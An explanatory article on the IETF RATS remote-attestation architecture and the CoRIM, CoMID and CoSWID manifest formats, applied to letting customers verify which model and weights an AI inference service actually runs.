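# IETF RATS reference values, endorsements and CoRIM manifests applied to AI workloads

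## Roles and messages in remote attestation

In remote attestation, one computer sends another a signed account of the hardware and software it runs, so that the recipient can decide whether to deal with it. A hospital might require such an account before it sends patient records to a server, and a company might require one before it lets a laptop onto its network. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject called Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS). *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334, January 2023) names the parties to such an exchange and the messages that pass between them, but leaves protocols and data formats to other documents.

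A customer who pays an AI service for a named model sends text to a server that someone else controls, and nothing in the exchange shows which model wrote the reply. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how an operator can profit by serving a smaller model of the same family or a quantized copy (one that stores its numbers at lower precision), or by sending only some of the requests to the cheaper model. The paper also reports attempts to detect such substitutions from outside. Text classifiers distinguished quantized models from the originals with about 50% accuracy, which is chance. A statistical test of the outputs did no better than chance when the operator substituted 20% of the replies. Comparing the service's outputs with those of a local copy run without random sampling was also inconclusive, because over 100 queries the local outputs never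 exactly matched those of the commercial services.

Some API resellers appear to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints at three "shadow APIs", resellers that offer leading models through routes they do not disclose. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check for the advertised model. On a medical benchmark, endpoints sold as Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 37%, compared with 83.82% for Google's own. The audit covered only three gray-market resellers, so its results cannot be generalized to the industry. Zhang and colleagues also stress that fingerprints are probabilistic and that a pass in one period is weak evidence about the next.

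In remote attestation, the server's hardware computes a hash, a short code derived from the program it loads, and signs the hash. The signed hash shows the customer that genuine hardware loaded something with that hash. To know whether it was the right program, the customer also needs someone to supply the hash that the right program should have.

### Digests, measurements and trusted execution environments

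A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. For instance, the 17.2-megabyte file *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-8bit / tokenizer.json*, shared by austinbv on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has a SHA-256 digest that starts with 6b9e4e7f. Changing a single character of the file would give an unrelated digest. A digital signature ties the digest to a key. The holder of a private key signs the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In remote attestation, a measurement is usually the digest of a component, ideally taken before the component runs.

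An operator with full control of a machine could make it report any digest, so it matters who takes the measurement. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region that the processor isolates from the operating system and from the software that manages virtual machines. The TEE's firmware hashes the region's initial code and data and signs the result with a hardware-specific key. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch et al., 2026) divides TEEs into those that isolate a single process, such as Intel SGX, and those that isolate a whole virtual machine, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. A virtual machine isolated this way is called a confidential virtual machine. SGX and SEV-SNP each report one measurement. TDX has five measurement registers, and software can update four of them at runtime, which is useful for measuring anything that arrives after startup, as model weights often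 do.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips extend the protection to graphics processors (GPUs), where most AI computation happens. The slowdown looks bearable. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 GPU and 64 simultaneous requests, Cai and colleagues measured a 2.88% loss of throughput and a 16.18% longer wait for the first token. They found that adoption by providers was missing, as was a way to distribute or check model hashes.

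Ordinary software has the same gap. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 TEE deployments and found that 88 lacked public source code, a public reference measurement or both, so an outsider could not rebuild the program and compare measurements. They tried to rebuild the other 27 and reproduced ten measurements, three of them only with information that the developers had not made public. Vendors may hold private expected values for some of the 88, but customers who cannot see those values have to trust the vendor.

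### An example service

An example is an agent service that runs in a confidential virtual machine with a GPU. Its model has 70 billion parameters, stored in 30 weight files, and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters. A tokenizer file holds the rules for splitting text into the units the model processes. An inference server, which is an ordinary program, loads the weights and answers requests. The operator adds a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before every conversation, and a list of tools the model may call, such as a web search or a database query. A law firm wants to send the service confidential contracts, but first wants to confirm that it consists of the components the operator advertises.

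Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is a real model of about this shape. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* shows its weights in 30 files, typically of 4.3 to 4.7 gigabytes. jsulz's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct bigtensor* gives the size as 70.6 billion parameters in a 16-bit format, or about 141 gigabytes, and offers a copy that merges all the weight files into one. The merged file holds the same weights but would match none of the 30 digests, because a digest identifies a file's bytes and the same model can be stored as different bytes.

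### The seven roles

Birkholz and colleagues define each role by the messages it produces and consumes. A single entity, such as a company or a machine, can hold several roles, and several entities can share one role.

The Attester is the system being evaluated, here the confidential virtual machine and its GPU. It has at least two parts: the Target Environment, which is measured, and the Attesting Environment, which takes the measurements and signs them. They must be isolated enough that the target cannot forge claims about itself. A Trusted Platform Module, the security chip in many PCs, stores and signs measurements but does not collect them, so the Attesting Environment in that case consists of the chip and whatever component sends it measurements.

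Attesters are often layered. In the RFC's example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it. The bootloader then becomes an Attesting Environment and measures the operating system kernel, which could do the same for an application. In the example service, the chain must extend past the inference server, because stopping there would leave 141 gigabytes of weights unmeasured. Attesters can also sit side by side. The RFC describes a router in which each slot produces its own Evidence and a main slot, the lead Attester, collects and forwards it. A virtual machine that collects Evidence from its GPU fits this description.

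The Verifier appraises the Evidence, and the Relying Party uses the outcome to decide whether to deal with the Attester. In the example, the Relying Party is the software that sends the law firm's contracts.

Two other roles supply the Verifier with outside knowledge. The Reference Value Provider states what the Evidence should contain, such as the digests of the 30 weight files. The Endorser vouches for what the Attester cannot credibly report about itself, such as that the processor keeps its signing key in hardware. In the RFC, a manufacturer typically holds both roles. AI services have more candidates for these roles, including the model's developer.

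Administrators typically fill the last two roles, which set the rules. The Verifier Owner decides how the Verifier appraises Evidence, and the Relying Party Owner decides which results are good enough for the purpose at hand. Two customers can therefore act differently on the same result.

### The messages

All the messages consist largely of claims, and a claim is a piece of asserted information, often a name with a value.

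| Message | From | To | What it might hold for the example service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Attester | Verifier | Digests of the firmware, inference server, weight files and system prompt |
| Reference values | Reference Value Provider | Verifier | The digests expected for each of these |
| Endorsement | Endorser | Verifier | A chip maker's certificate for the processor's signing key |
| Appraisal Policy for Evidence | Verifier Owner | Verifier | A rule that all 30 weight files must match |
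| Attestation Result | Verifier | Relying Party | A statement that the service runs the named model |
| Appraisal Policy for Attestation Results | Relying Party Owner | Relying Party | A rule that contracts go only to services with a recent positive result |

The Attester must collect the claims in Evidence in a way that the Target Environment cannot falsify, and must bind them to that environment. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could submit Evidence from a well-kept machine in place of Evidence from a bad one. Evidence also needs protection in transit and a way to tell how old it is.

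The RFC describes three ways to establish how recent the claims are. The Attester can sign a timestamp if it has a clock that others can trust, which many TEEs lack. The Verifier can send an unpredictable number, called a nonce, for the Attester to sign along with the claims. A separate distributor can also periodically send everyone a new identifier. A nonce dates only the signature, not the claims being signed. For example, a service could hash its weights at startup in March and sign the digest with a fresh nonce in June. The RFC makes the signer responsible for ensuring that such old values still hold.

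The usual format for Evidence in this family of standards is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT). RFC 9711 (Lundblade, Mandyam et al., *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, April 2025) defines it as a set of claims whose authenticity and integrity are protected, encoded as JSON text or in the more compact binary format CBOR. The first example in the RFC has five claims: a nonce, a device identifier much like a serial number, a manufacturer number, and the software's name and version. A nonce must have at least 64 bits of entropy. No claim is required in general, so each community of users writes a profile that specifies which claims its tokens carry. Tokens can be nested, which suits a virtual machine with a GPU. Attestation Results can use the same format.

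A Verifier can check whether a claim equals a single reference value, belongs to a set, falls within a range or agrees with another claim. Equality is the natural test for a weight file, but a range of acceptable versions may be enough for firmware.

An endorsement is often a certificate in which the manufacturer signs a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the device. This lets the Verifier tell a real chip's signature from a forgery, but a genuine device may still not be one that should be accepted. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same maker.

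An Attestation Result can be a simple yes or no, or a longer set of claims. Evidence tends to be specific to a vendor and a device. A Verifier can translate it into neutral terms, so the law firm's software doesn't have to parse Intel, AMD and Nvidia formats. By default, the Relying Party treats the Attester as non-compliant until an authentic result satisfies its policy.

### Passport and background check

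RFC 9334 describes two main routes for these messages. In the passport pattern, the Attester sends Evidence to the Verifier and gets back an Attestation Result, which it keeps and can show to any number of Relying Parties. In the background-check pattern, the Attester sends its Evidence to the Relying Party, which forwards it unread to the Verifier and receives the Attestation Result.

For the example service, the passport model would require fewer appraisals. The operator could renew the result every hour, for example, and present it to each customer who connects. The customer would depend on a result up to an hour old, from a Verifier that the operator contacted. With a background check, the law firm can pick the Verifier and ask for a fresh result, but this requires an appraisal for each request, or at least for each session. The firm also handles the Evidence, which may expose details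 of the system. The two models can be mixed, with a Relying Party running the Verifier on its own machine or returning the result to the Attester for use with other Relying Parties.

Every Relying Party has to read Attestation Results, but only the Verifier has to read Evidence. For the passport pattern, "Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture" therefore concludes that a common format matters more for Attestation Results than for Evidence.

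Both patterns depend on trust configured beforehand. The RFC calls the basic unit of this trust a trust anchor, which is a public key with data that limits what the key's holder may vouch for.

The Relying Party stores a trust anchor for the Verifier, and can have the Verifier attest to its own state first. The Relying Party also has to trust its owner's policy. The Verifier stores trust anchors for Endorsers, usually chip makers. It can instead store the keys of individual machines, which narrows its trust to hardware in a known place. This can be worthwhile because physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible.

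The Attester also has reason to check whether it can trust the recipients of its Evidence, because Evidence can contain personal data or reveal that a machine runs weak firmware. Endorsers, Reference Value Providers and Verifier Owners may want similar assurance before they send anything to a Verifier.

A TEE moves trust from the operator's honesty to the integrity of the hardware manufacturer, as Cai and colleagues write, but the customer also depends on the Verifier and on whoever supplied the reference values. An attacker who can change those values, or the policy that uses them, can get a bad system approved without tampering with the Attester.

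### The machine learning case in the RFC

Birkholz and colleagues list confidential machine learning model protection among their seven use cases. A manufacturer sells devices that contain a model and wants to keep its details from attackers, possibly including the customer who bought the device. A protected environment in the device attests to the manufacturer's service. If the appraisal succeeds, the service releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device. The Attester is the device that wants to run the model, and the Relying Party is the server that holds it.

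This is almost the reverse of the law firm's problem. In the RFC's use case, the owner of a secret model checks a machine before entrusting the model to it. The law firm wants to know which model it is dealing with, so the measurements must include the model itself. The RFC's next use case, confidential data protection, is a closer fit. In it, the holder of health records, payroll data or business plans checks a system before releasing them. The architecture covers a customer who sends contracts to an AI service in that general form, but neither use case explains how to describe a model.

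### Actual state and reference state

RFC 9334 is somewhat unclear about how endorsements differ from reference values, since both reach the Verifier from outside the Attester. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) resolves this by classifying messages by the kind of state they describe. It will update RFC 9334 and take precedence where the two disagree about endorsements and reference values. In late November, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page showed draft 13, dated October 14, 2026, in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as an RFC.

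Actual state is what is true of one Attester at one time, with a single value for each claim about each Target Environment. Reference state is what may or may not be true, and it can hold many values for the same claim. For example, it is actual state that the seventh weight file on a machine has digest X, and reference state that the file may have digest X or Y, but never Z. Evidence, endorsements and Attestation Results describe actual state, and only reference values describe reference state. The appraisal policy describes neither, because it is the rule for comparing them. A statement that a processor keeps its signing key in hardware is therefore an endorsement, because it describes the processor as it is, while a statement that the processor's firmware should have a certain digest is a reference value.

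Some endorsements are conditional. A certification might apply to a device only if its serial number falls in a certain range and its firmware has a certain configuration. The Verifier starts with the unconditional claims, adds every conditional claim whose condition is met by the claims it already has, and repeats until it can add nothing more. An AI equivalent might be a testing laboratory's statement that any model with these 30 file digests has passed a particular evaluation. Evidence alone could not show that the model had passed, but if its digests matched, the laboratory's claim would apply. Thaler and colleagues assign the matching rule for such conditions to the Endorser rather than the Verifier Owner, because the rule determines whether the claim applies, not whether the Attester is trustworthy. They concede that this complicates the Verifier, which may need to read several kinds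 of matching rule.

Endorsements can also go out of date while the device stays the same. An Endorser might declare devices with firmware measurement H trusted, then find a vulnerability and declare them untrusted. Both statements carry valid signatures. Thaler and colleagues therefore want formats to attach a validity period to the content. CoRIM, the manifest format that the RATS group is drafting for reference values and endorsements, does this. An intermediary can still pass on the old statement and withhold the new one, so the Verifier also needs a trusted source for the current set of Endorsements, or a separate way to learn of revocations.

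When there are several Endorsers, the Verifier has to know which one to trust for which component. An operating system vendor may be a good authority on its own software but not on the processor underneath. Thaler and colleagues assign this decision to the Appraisal Policy for Evidence. Evidence may help the Verifier find candidate endorsements, but if a claim in the Evidence could decide which Endorser to trust, the Attester would be choosing who vouches for it. In the example service, the Verifier Owner would have to state in the policy which Endorser to trust for the processor, for the weights and for the system prompt.

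## What a CoRIM manifest contains and how it is signed

The Verifier for the example service needs statements from several parties, such as the chip maker, the model's developer and the operator, and it has to identify who made each one. The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a file format for such statements. A CoRIM holds reference values and endorsements, and is normally signed by the party that wrote them. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) specifies the format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that the IETF may still change.

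CoRIM builds on three other IETF standards. Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR) encodes the same kinds of data as JSON (numbers, text, lists, and maps from names to values) in a compact binary form. Concise Data Definition Language (CDDL) is a notation for specifying which fields are required or optional in a CBOR or JSON document. CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) defines how to sign and encrypt CBOR data.

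### The fields of the container

A CoRIM is a CBOR map with six fields, keyed by numbers instead of names to save space. Only the identifier and the tags are mandatory.

| Number | Field | Mandatory | What it might hold for the example service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identifier | Yes | A text name chosen by the model's developer |
| 1 | Tags | Yes | A CoSWID tag that lists the 30 weight files with their digests |
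| 2 | Dependent manifests | No | The web address of a manifest for the inference server |
| 3 | Profile | No | The identifier of a document with extra rules for this kind of Attester |
| 4 | Validity period | No | December 1, 2026 to March 1, 2027 |
| 5 | Entities | No | The developer's name, with the role of manifest creator |

A CoRIM manifest's identifier is either text or a UUID, a 128-bit number that software can generate without consulting a central registry. It only has to be unique among manifests from the same issuer. The tags inside the manifest have their own identifiers, which have to be globally unique because Verifiers use them to look up tags and link one tag to another.

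The tags hold the actual statements. A CoMID tag describes hardware and firmware modules, a CoSWID tag describes a software product, and a CoTL tag lists other tags that the Verifier should use. One manifest can contain several kinds of tag. The RATS group is also working on a tag for distributing trust anchors.

The field for dependent manifests gives addresses where the Verifier can find related manifests, certificates or other files. The Verifier may ignore these addresses. The author can add a file's expected digest, and a Verifier that fetches the file must check the digest and must not use the file if the check fails. The operator of the example service could link to the model developer's manifest and include a digest to pin its exact contents.

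A validity period has an optional start and a mandatory end. By setting one, the signer commits to maintaining information about the manifest's status for that time. The Verifier must discard manifests that have expired or that an authorized source has revoked. A short period limits how long an outdated statement can circulate, but the signer has to reissue the manifest more often.

The entities field lists the organizations behind the manifest and their roles. Anyone can enter a name there, so the name doesn't prove who is behind the manifest. The Verifier attributes the manifest's claims to the holder of the key that signed it. The draft is slightly inconsistent about the roles. In one sentence it describes manifest creator as the only role it defines, but its CDDL schema also defines a manifest signer, and other passages contain rules for that role.

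### Signatures

A signed CoRIM must carry its creator's signature. With a single signer, the COSE structure has four parts: a protected header, an unprotected header, the payload and the signature. The signature covers the payload and the protected header, so any change to either can be detected.

The protected header gives the signature algorithm, the content type and the signer's identity. Signers can identify themselves in a standard set of claims, with an issuer name and optional start and expiry times, or in an older map specific to CoRIM. If they use both, the names and times must match. These times are separate from the manifest's own validity period.

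The signer should include a certificate for the signing key, and the Verifier has to trace that certificate back to one of its trust anchors. Birkholz and colleagues do not specify how the Verifier gets those trust anchors. The format therefore lets the law firm's Verifier confirm that a certain key signed the reference values for the weights, but someone still has to decide whether that key belongs to a trustworthy party.

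Several parties, such as a model's developer and an auditor, can sign the same manifest. They use a related COSE structure that holds a list of signatures, each with headers that identify the signer and the algorithm. Each party signs the same payload independently, and the creator's signature comes first in the list. A single party can also use this structure to sign with two algorithms, which would be useful while its customers move from one to the other.

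When a manifest has several signers, the Verifier must check at least the creator's signature before accepting the manifest for further processing. The Appraisal Policy for Evidence can require more. If the law firm wants to rely on the auditor's signature, it has to make sure that the policy requires that signature and that the Verifier has a trust anchor for the auditor.

Draft 12, the current version, does not yet fully support multiple signatures. It proposes a media type for signed manifests, `application/rim+cose`, which lets receiving software identify the kind of file. The definition of this media type covers only the structure with a single signature, so a manifest with several signatures has no suitable media type.

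A signer can also sign only a hash of the manifest. The payload is then the digest, and the protected header gives the hash algorithm, the type of the original document and, optionally, a place to find it. The Verifier has to obtain the manifest separately, hash it and compare the digests. The method comes from RFC 9995, published by the IETF in July 2026. It would suit a signing service that holds the key on a separate machine, because that machine would need to receive only a few dozen bytes, whatever the manifest's length. The draft also allows a detached payload, where the signature covers the full manifest but the manifest is sent separately.

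An unsigned manifest is acceptable if it arrives inside another signed document or over a secure channel. The Verifier then attributes the claims to whoever authenticated as the sender. The manifest must state this origin in an entity with the manifest-signer role. If a sender logs in with a password or an access token, the Verifier has no public key to record and should create a local identity for the sender. If the Verifier cannot establish the origin, the policy may let it treat the manifest as its own.

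This works for a direct connection, but the draft doesn't define how to transfer the signer role when an unsigned manifest crosses several links with different kinds of authentication. Reference values for a popular open-weight model would probably travel through mirrors and resellers, so their author would do better to sign them.

### Activating tags with a CoTL

A Verifier can use a manifest's tags as soon as it accepts the manifest, unless the Verifier's owner has a policy that requires a Concise Tag List (CoTL). A CoTL contains its own identifier, the identifiers of one or more other tags, and a mandatory validity period. Under such a policy, the Verifier discards every tag that no valid CoTL has activated.

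The tags on a CoTL become active together, and the Verifier must reject the whole list if it lacks any of them. Suppose the operator of the example service upgrades to a model with new weights and a new tokenizer, each with its own tag, and issues a CoTL that names both. If the tokenizer's tag never reaches the Verifier, the tag for the new weights stays inactive too, so the Verifier does not use the new reference values for the weights without those for the tokenizer.

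The rule does not guarantee that the machine runs matching versions of the weights and tokenizer. The Verifier activates the tags on every list that is valid at the time of appraisal, and a new list does not automatically cancel an old one. While both are valid, a machine with the old weights and the new tokenizer could match one tag from each list. To prevent this, the operator could let the old list expire before the new one starts, or the Verifier Owner could write a policy that rejects mixed versions.

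When tags come from several suppliers, one supplier or an integrator (a company that assembles the system from their parts) can issue a single list for all of them. Several parties can also issue separate lists, and the policy determines how the Verifier combines them. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a Verifier Owner ignores any tag that a supplier has activated until a trusted integrator also activates it.

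CoTLs with short validity periods would also help against an intermediary who passes on old statements and withholds new ones. Once the old list expired, the Verifier would have no active tags from it, and the appraisal would fail instead of succeeding on outdated values.

### What a profile may change

The basic CoRIM format is meant for many kinds of hardware and software. A profile is a document that adapts the format to one kind. It specifies which optional parts of a CoRIM authors must use, which they must not use, and what they may add. A manifest identifies its profile by a URI or an object identifier (OID).

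A profile can limit a field to some of its normal values and require Verifiers to support triples that are otherwise optional. Triples are the statements in a CoMID tag that link a component to its measurements or keys. A profile can also add fields, data types and triples, but only where the basic format allows extensions. It may not change the syntax or meaning of anything in the basic format, reuse numbers that already have a registered meaning, or make support for mandatory triples optional.

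Every profile must specify how to represent the keys that verify Evidence and how to associate them with the Attesting Environment. Profiles should be published, and any change to a profile requires a new identifier, so that each identifier always refers to a single set of rules.

A Verifier that does not know a manifest's profile must reject the entire manifest, including parts it could read. The profile affects how to interpret the tags and can add rules for comparing values. If a Verifier skipped an unfamiliar condition and applied the rest, it might approve a system that the manifest's author meant to exclude.

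A new CoRIM profile is useless until Verifiers support it. If a model developer created a profile for weight files, existing Verifiers would have to reject manifests that used it. The developer could avoid this by omitting the profile and using only the basic format, but would then have to describe the model with fields designed for firmware and ordinary software.

A manifest can name only one profile. A system with parts from several manufacturers may need several profiles, and therefore several manifests. One party can bundle those manifests into a collection and sign them together. The draft includes an example with two manifests under different profiles. One has a CoMID tag with a reference value, and it links to the other, which has a CoSWID tag for a fictional product called Gadget Firmware.

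### Published profiles

The profiles published so far describe processors, their firmware, and the isolated environments that run on them. All are Internet-Drafts written mostly by employees of the chip makers concerned, and the RATS group has not adopted any of them.

*A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Endorsements* (Fossati, Deshpande and Birkholz, 2026) covers devices built to Arm's PSA security framework. For each firmware component, a manifest must include at least one digest and an identifier for the component's signer; the name and version are optional. The profile also covers the keys used to verify a device's Evidence. It adds a field for the number of a PSA Certified security certificate, which the Verifier applies only if the device has the certified hardware and firmware. Another addition is a triple for recording that one firmware version updates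 or patches another, and whether the change fixes a security flaw. Model developers might want to make similar statements about successive versions of a model.

The basic format is unfinished, so profiles can become inconsistent with it. The PSA profile's example of a certification claim uses number 9 for the conditional endorsement triple, but draft 12 reserves 9 and assigns conditional endorsements number 10. A Verifier that followed draft 12 would not recognize the claim in the example.

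Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) provides isolated virtual machines called realms. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026) defines one profile for the platform and another for the realm. The platform profile covers firmware, configuration and verification keys, among other things. The realm profile requires the measurement of the realm's initial state. It also allows up to four measurements that can change while the realm runs, and a value that personalizes the realm. Realms have no identifier of their own, so the initial measurement also serves as one.

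The realm profile is the closest of these to an AI service, since an inference server could run in a realm. However, it has no separate entries for a model's files. An operator could add the files' digests to a runtime measurement, but the manifest would then give only the expected final value, and a customer could not tell from it which files were included.

*Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2026) adds measurement types specific to Intel hardware and reference values that match a range or a subset instead of a single value. The profile also covers Evidence, and it adapts CoRIM and several other standards, including the EAT token format.

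Another Intel profile, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), defines a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud provider. The machine must support Intel's SGX or TDX. The law firm could use this statement to learn whose hardware would process its contracts without relying on the machine's own report or on the attestation service.

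The IETF's list of RATS documents from late November 2026 includes no CoRIM profile for AMD processors or Nvidia GPUs, but participants on the RATS mailing list have discussed a draft profile for AMD's SEV-SNP.

Nobody appears to have published a CoRIM profile for AI models, tokenizers or agents, but the IETF lists several individual drafts on attestation for AI. *Attestation of AI Inference Model Admission and Runtime Binding Using RATS* and *Evidence for AI Inference Execution and Result Binding Using RATS* both have versions from the last week of November. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, from July, is a profile of COSE and CBOR Web Tokens for confidential AI inference. As their titles suggest, these drafts are mainly about what an AI service should report. A profile for AI reference values would have to standardize what the Verifier compares those reports with.

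### History and status of the draft

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* began as an individual proposal on July 12, 2021, and reached its fourth version in July 2022 (Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, 2022). The RATS group issued a call for adoption on August 3, 2022, and posted its own first version on September 6. The text has grown a good deal since then, to 116 pages in March 2025 (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2025), 147 in July 2026 (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) and 163 in draft 12, dated November 1, 2026.

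The CoRIM specification has drawn repeated complaints about its length and difficulty. In August 2025, Michael Richardson, the shepherd who guides the document through the approval process, called it "complex/tedious", though he considered the format necessary and well designed (document history of draft 10, Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, 2026). He thought another implementation would help, because the draft's authors had written nearly all the existing ones. Independent programmers are more likely to find ambiguities in a specification, since they have only the text to go by.

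The group began its last call for comments on draft 09 on October 27, 2025. In January 2026, Fioccola reviewed that draft for the IETF's Operational Directorate, which checks whether standards are practical to run (Fioccola, 2026, *draft-ietf-rats-corim-09 early Opsdir review*). His main complaint was that the draft had no section on operations. He wanted one that described how people would deploy and manage CoRIM, including possible backward compatibility problems. He also suggested explaining earlier how a Verifier uses a manifest, adding an overview of the document's structure, and perhaps moving part of the text to a separate draft.

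Draft 12 outlines its structure in the introduction but still has no section on operations. The group had set a March 2026 milestone to split the document for readability, but the data format and the reference Verifier remain in one text. The missing advice on operations would matter to an AI company that updates its models often, because it would have to replace reference values just as often without causing Verifiers to reject either the old or the new release too early.

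As of November 26, 2026, draft 12 was the newest version and was still in working group last call, 13 months after the call began. It is intended to become a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. After the last call, the draft needs approval from the IETF's steering group, which has already approved the companion document on endorsements.

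## How CoMID and CoSWID describe modules and software

An expected value for the example service must identify a part of the system and describe the state it should be in. A CoMID tag can hold many kinds of value, such as digests, version numbers and operating modes, whereas a CoSWID tag mainly lists files with their hashes.

### Naming an environment in CoMID

Every statement in a CoMID tag is about an environment, which can be a whole Attester, an Attesting Environment or a Target Environment, depending on the kind of statement. The CoRIM draft (Birkholz et al.) allows an environment to be named by its class, instance, group or a combination of these.

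A class covers all environments of one kind, such as every processor of a certain type. It has five optional fields. The class ID is an object identifier, a UUID or a string of bytes, and the draft recommends using a class ID where possible. The vendor field names the organization that chose the values of the other fields. The model field describes the product. The layer is a number giving the environment's place in a sequence, such as the order in which pieces of startup code run. The index distinguishes identical parts, such as network cards in one chassis or GPUs of the same type in one server.

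The "model" field refers to a product model, not a machine learning model. The draft defines it as a product, generation and family. For the GPU in the example service, the vendor might be "NVIDIA" and the model "H100". An author who fills in the model must also fill in the vendor. The draft does not forbid an author from treating a language model as a product and writing its name in this field, but a Verifier would only compare the name as text.

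An instance identifies a single environment, such as one chip. The identifier must be reliably bound to that environment, so it is often the chip's unique public key or a digest of that key. A group identifies a set of Attesters and is useful when each machine should remain anonymous within the set.

The choice of name determines how widely a statement applies. A chip maker can publish one firmware digest for a whole class, while a statement that a particular server belongs to a cloud provider must name an instance.

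Names must also be collision-resistant, meaning that two parties are very unlikely to choose the same one by accident. For a class, the combination of fields must meet this requirement. A class identified only by index 0 would not, because many unrelated parts have index 0. A Verifier uses the name to find the environment in the Evidence, so whoever writes a manifest has to know how the Attester's Evidence names its parts.

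### Measurement keys and values

An environment can contain several elements that the Attester measures separately. A network card, for example, might have a bootloader and a main firmware image. A measurement key identifies the element a value belongs to. The key can be a number, text, a UUID or an object identifier, and it can refer to either a kind of element or one particular element. It is optional, and a measurement without one is called "anonymous" in the draft. Authors can cover several elements with one combined measurement, but a Verifier then can't tell which element changed.

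Each measurement holds one or more values in numbered fields. Some fields have special forms that accept more than one value.

| Number | Field | Content | Forms that accept several values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Version | Version text, with an optional numbering scheme | None |
| 1 | Security version number | An integer that rises with security fixes | Minimum |
| 2 | Digests | Hashes of one object under different algorithms | None |
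| 3 | Flags | Operating modes, each true or false | None |
| 4 | Raw value | The bytes themselves, not a hash | Mask |
| 14 | Integrity registers | Digests listed by register name or number | Several digests per register |
| 15 | Integer range | An integer or a range of integers | Range |
| 16 | Boolean | True or false | None |
| 17 | Integer | A whole number | Range, set |
| 18 | Text | A text string | Set |
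| 19 | Bytes | A byte string | Set |
| 20 | Float | A floating-point number | Range, set |

Other fields hold a name, a serial number, network addresses, unique identifiers and the cryptographic keys that the environment protects.

The version usually changes with every update, but the security version number changes only when an update matters for security. It can never go down, because rolling back to a version with a known flaw is a form of attack. Suppose a vendor fixes a serious flaw in its firmware and raises the number from 6 to 7. A manifest with a minimum of 7 accepts the fixed release and rejects older ones. It also accepts every later release, including ones the vendor has not yet written, so the manifest's author is trusting the vendor's future work.

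Digests have no such flexible form. Each entry in a digest list pairs a hash value with its algorithm, and no algorithm may appear twice. A SHA-256 digest and a SHA-384 digest in the same list therefore describe the same file, not two acceptable alternatives. To accept either of two files, an author normally has to write a separate statement for each.

The draft defines eleven flags, including ones that show whether an environment is in debug or recovery mode, whether its memory is confidential, and whether it accepts updates without a restart. A missing flag means the mode is unknown, not that it is off. The law firm would probably want the debug flag to be false, since debug modes often let an operator read memory that is otherwise protected.

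A raw value is useful for short settings that the Attester reports directly. The vendor decides how to encode it, and the Verifier can compare the bytes without interpreting them. A mask limits the comparison to certain bits. If only the two lowest bits of an eight-bit register affect security, the mask 00000011 makes the Verifier ignore the other six.

Integrity registers suit hardware such as a Trusted Platform Module, which keeps its measurements in numbered registers. The draft treats several digests for one register as alternative acceptable states. However, the rule against repeating an algorithm applies here too, so the field can't list two acceptable SHA-256 digests for the same register. In the draft's example, the alternatives use different algorithms.

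Fields 16 to 20 are for values that have no field of their own. The basic format gives them no meaning, so a profile must define what each one measures and in what unit or encoding. A plain value must match exactly. A set lists two or more alternatives, and a range includes its limits but may be unbounded on one side. For example, a profile could use the float field for an AI model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its replies are, and a manifest could then accept anything from 0 to 0.7. A profile could also use the bytes field for SHA-256 digests, which would let a manifest list a set of accepted digests.

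Numbers in different fields never match, even when they are equal. If the Evidence gives a temperature as the integer 1 and the manifest specifies the float 1.0, the comparison fails. The older-style integer range in field 15 overlaps with field 17, but a Verifier does not compare the two.

In fields 16 to 20, sets and ranges may appear only in conditions that a Verifier tests, including reference values. They may not appear in the claims a Verifier records about an Attester, because those claims describe actual state rather than reference state.

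### Reference values

CoMID takes the term "triple" from the Resource Description Framework, a web standard for describing data. In that standard, a triple has a subject, a predicate and an object, as in "this firmware / should have / this digest". CoMID leaves out the predicate because the type of triple implies it.

Every Verifier must implement three types: reference values, endorsed values and conditional endorsements. It should also implement the other six, but the draft allows for Verifiers that can't, for instance because they have little memory or handle only a few kinds of Attester.

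A reference value triple names a Target Environment and gives the measurements that the Reference Value Provider expects from it. The following triple is shortened from an example in the draft, for a device from the fictional manufacturer Acme. The text between slashes is commentary.

```
[
  { 0: { 0: 560(h'61636d65...30303031') } },   / class, with its class ID /
  [ {
      0: "psa.software-component",             / measurement key /
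      1: {
        2: [ [ "sha-256", h'9a271f2a...e3ab86aa' ] ],  / digest /
        11: "PRoT",                            / component name /
        13: [ 560(h'53787963...973f7aa3') ]    / key identifier /
      }
  } ]
]
```

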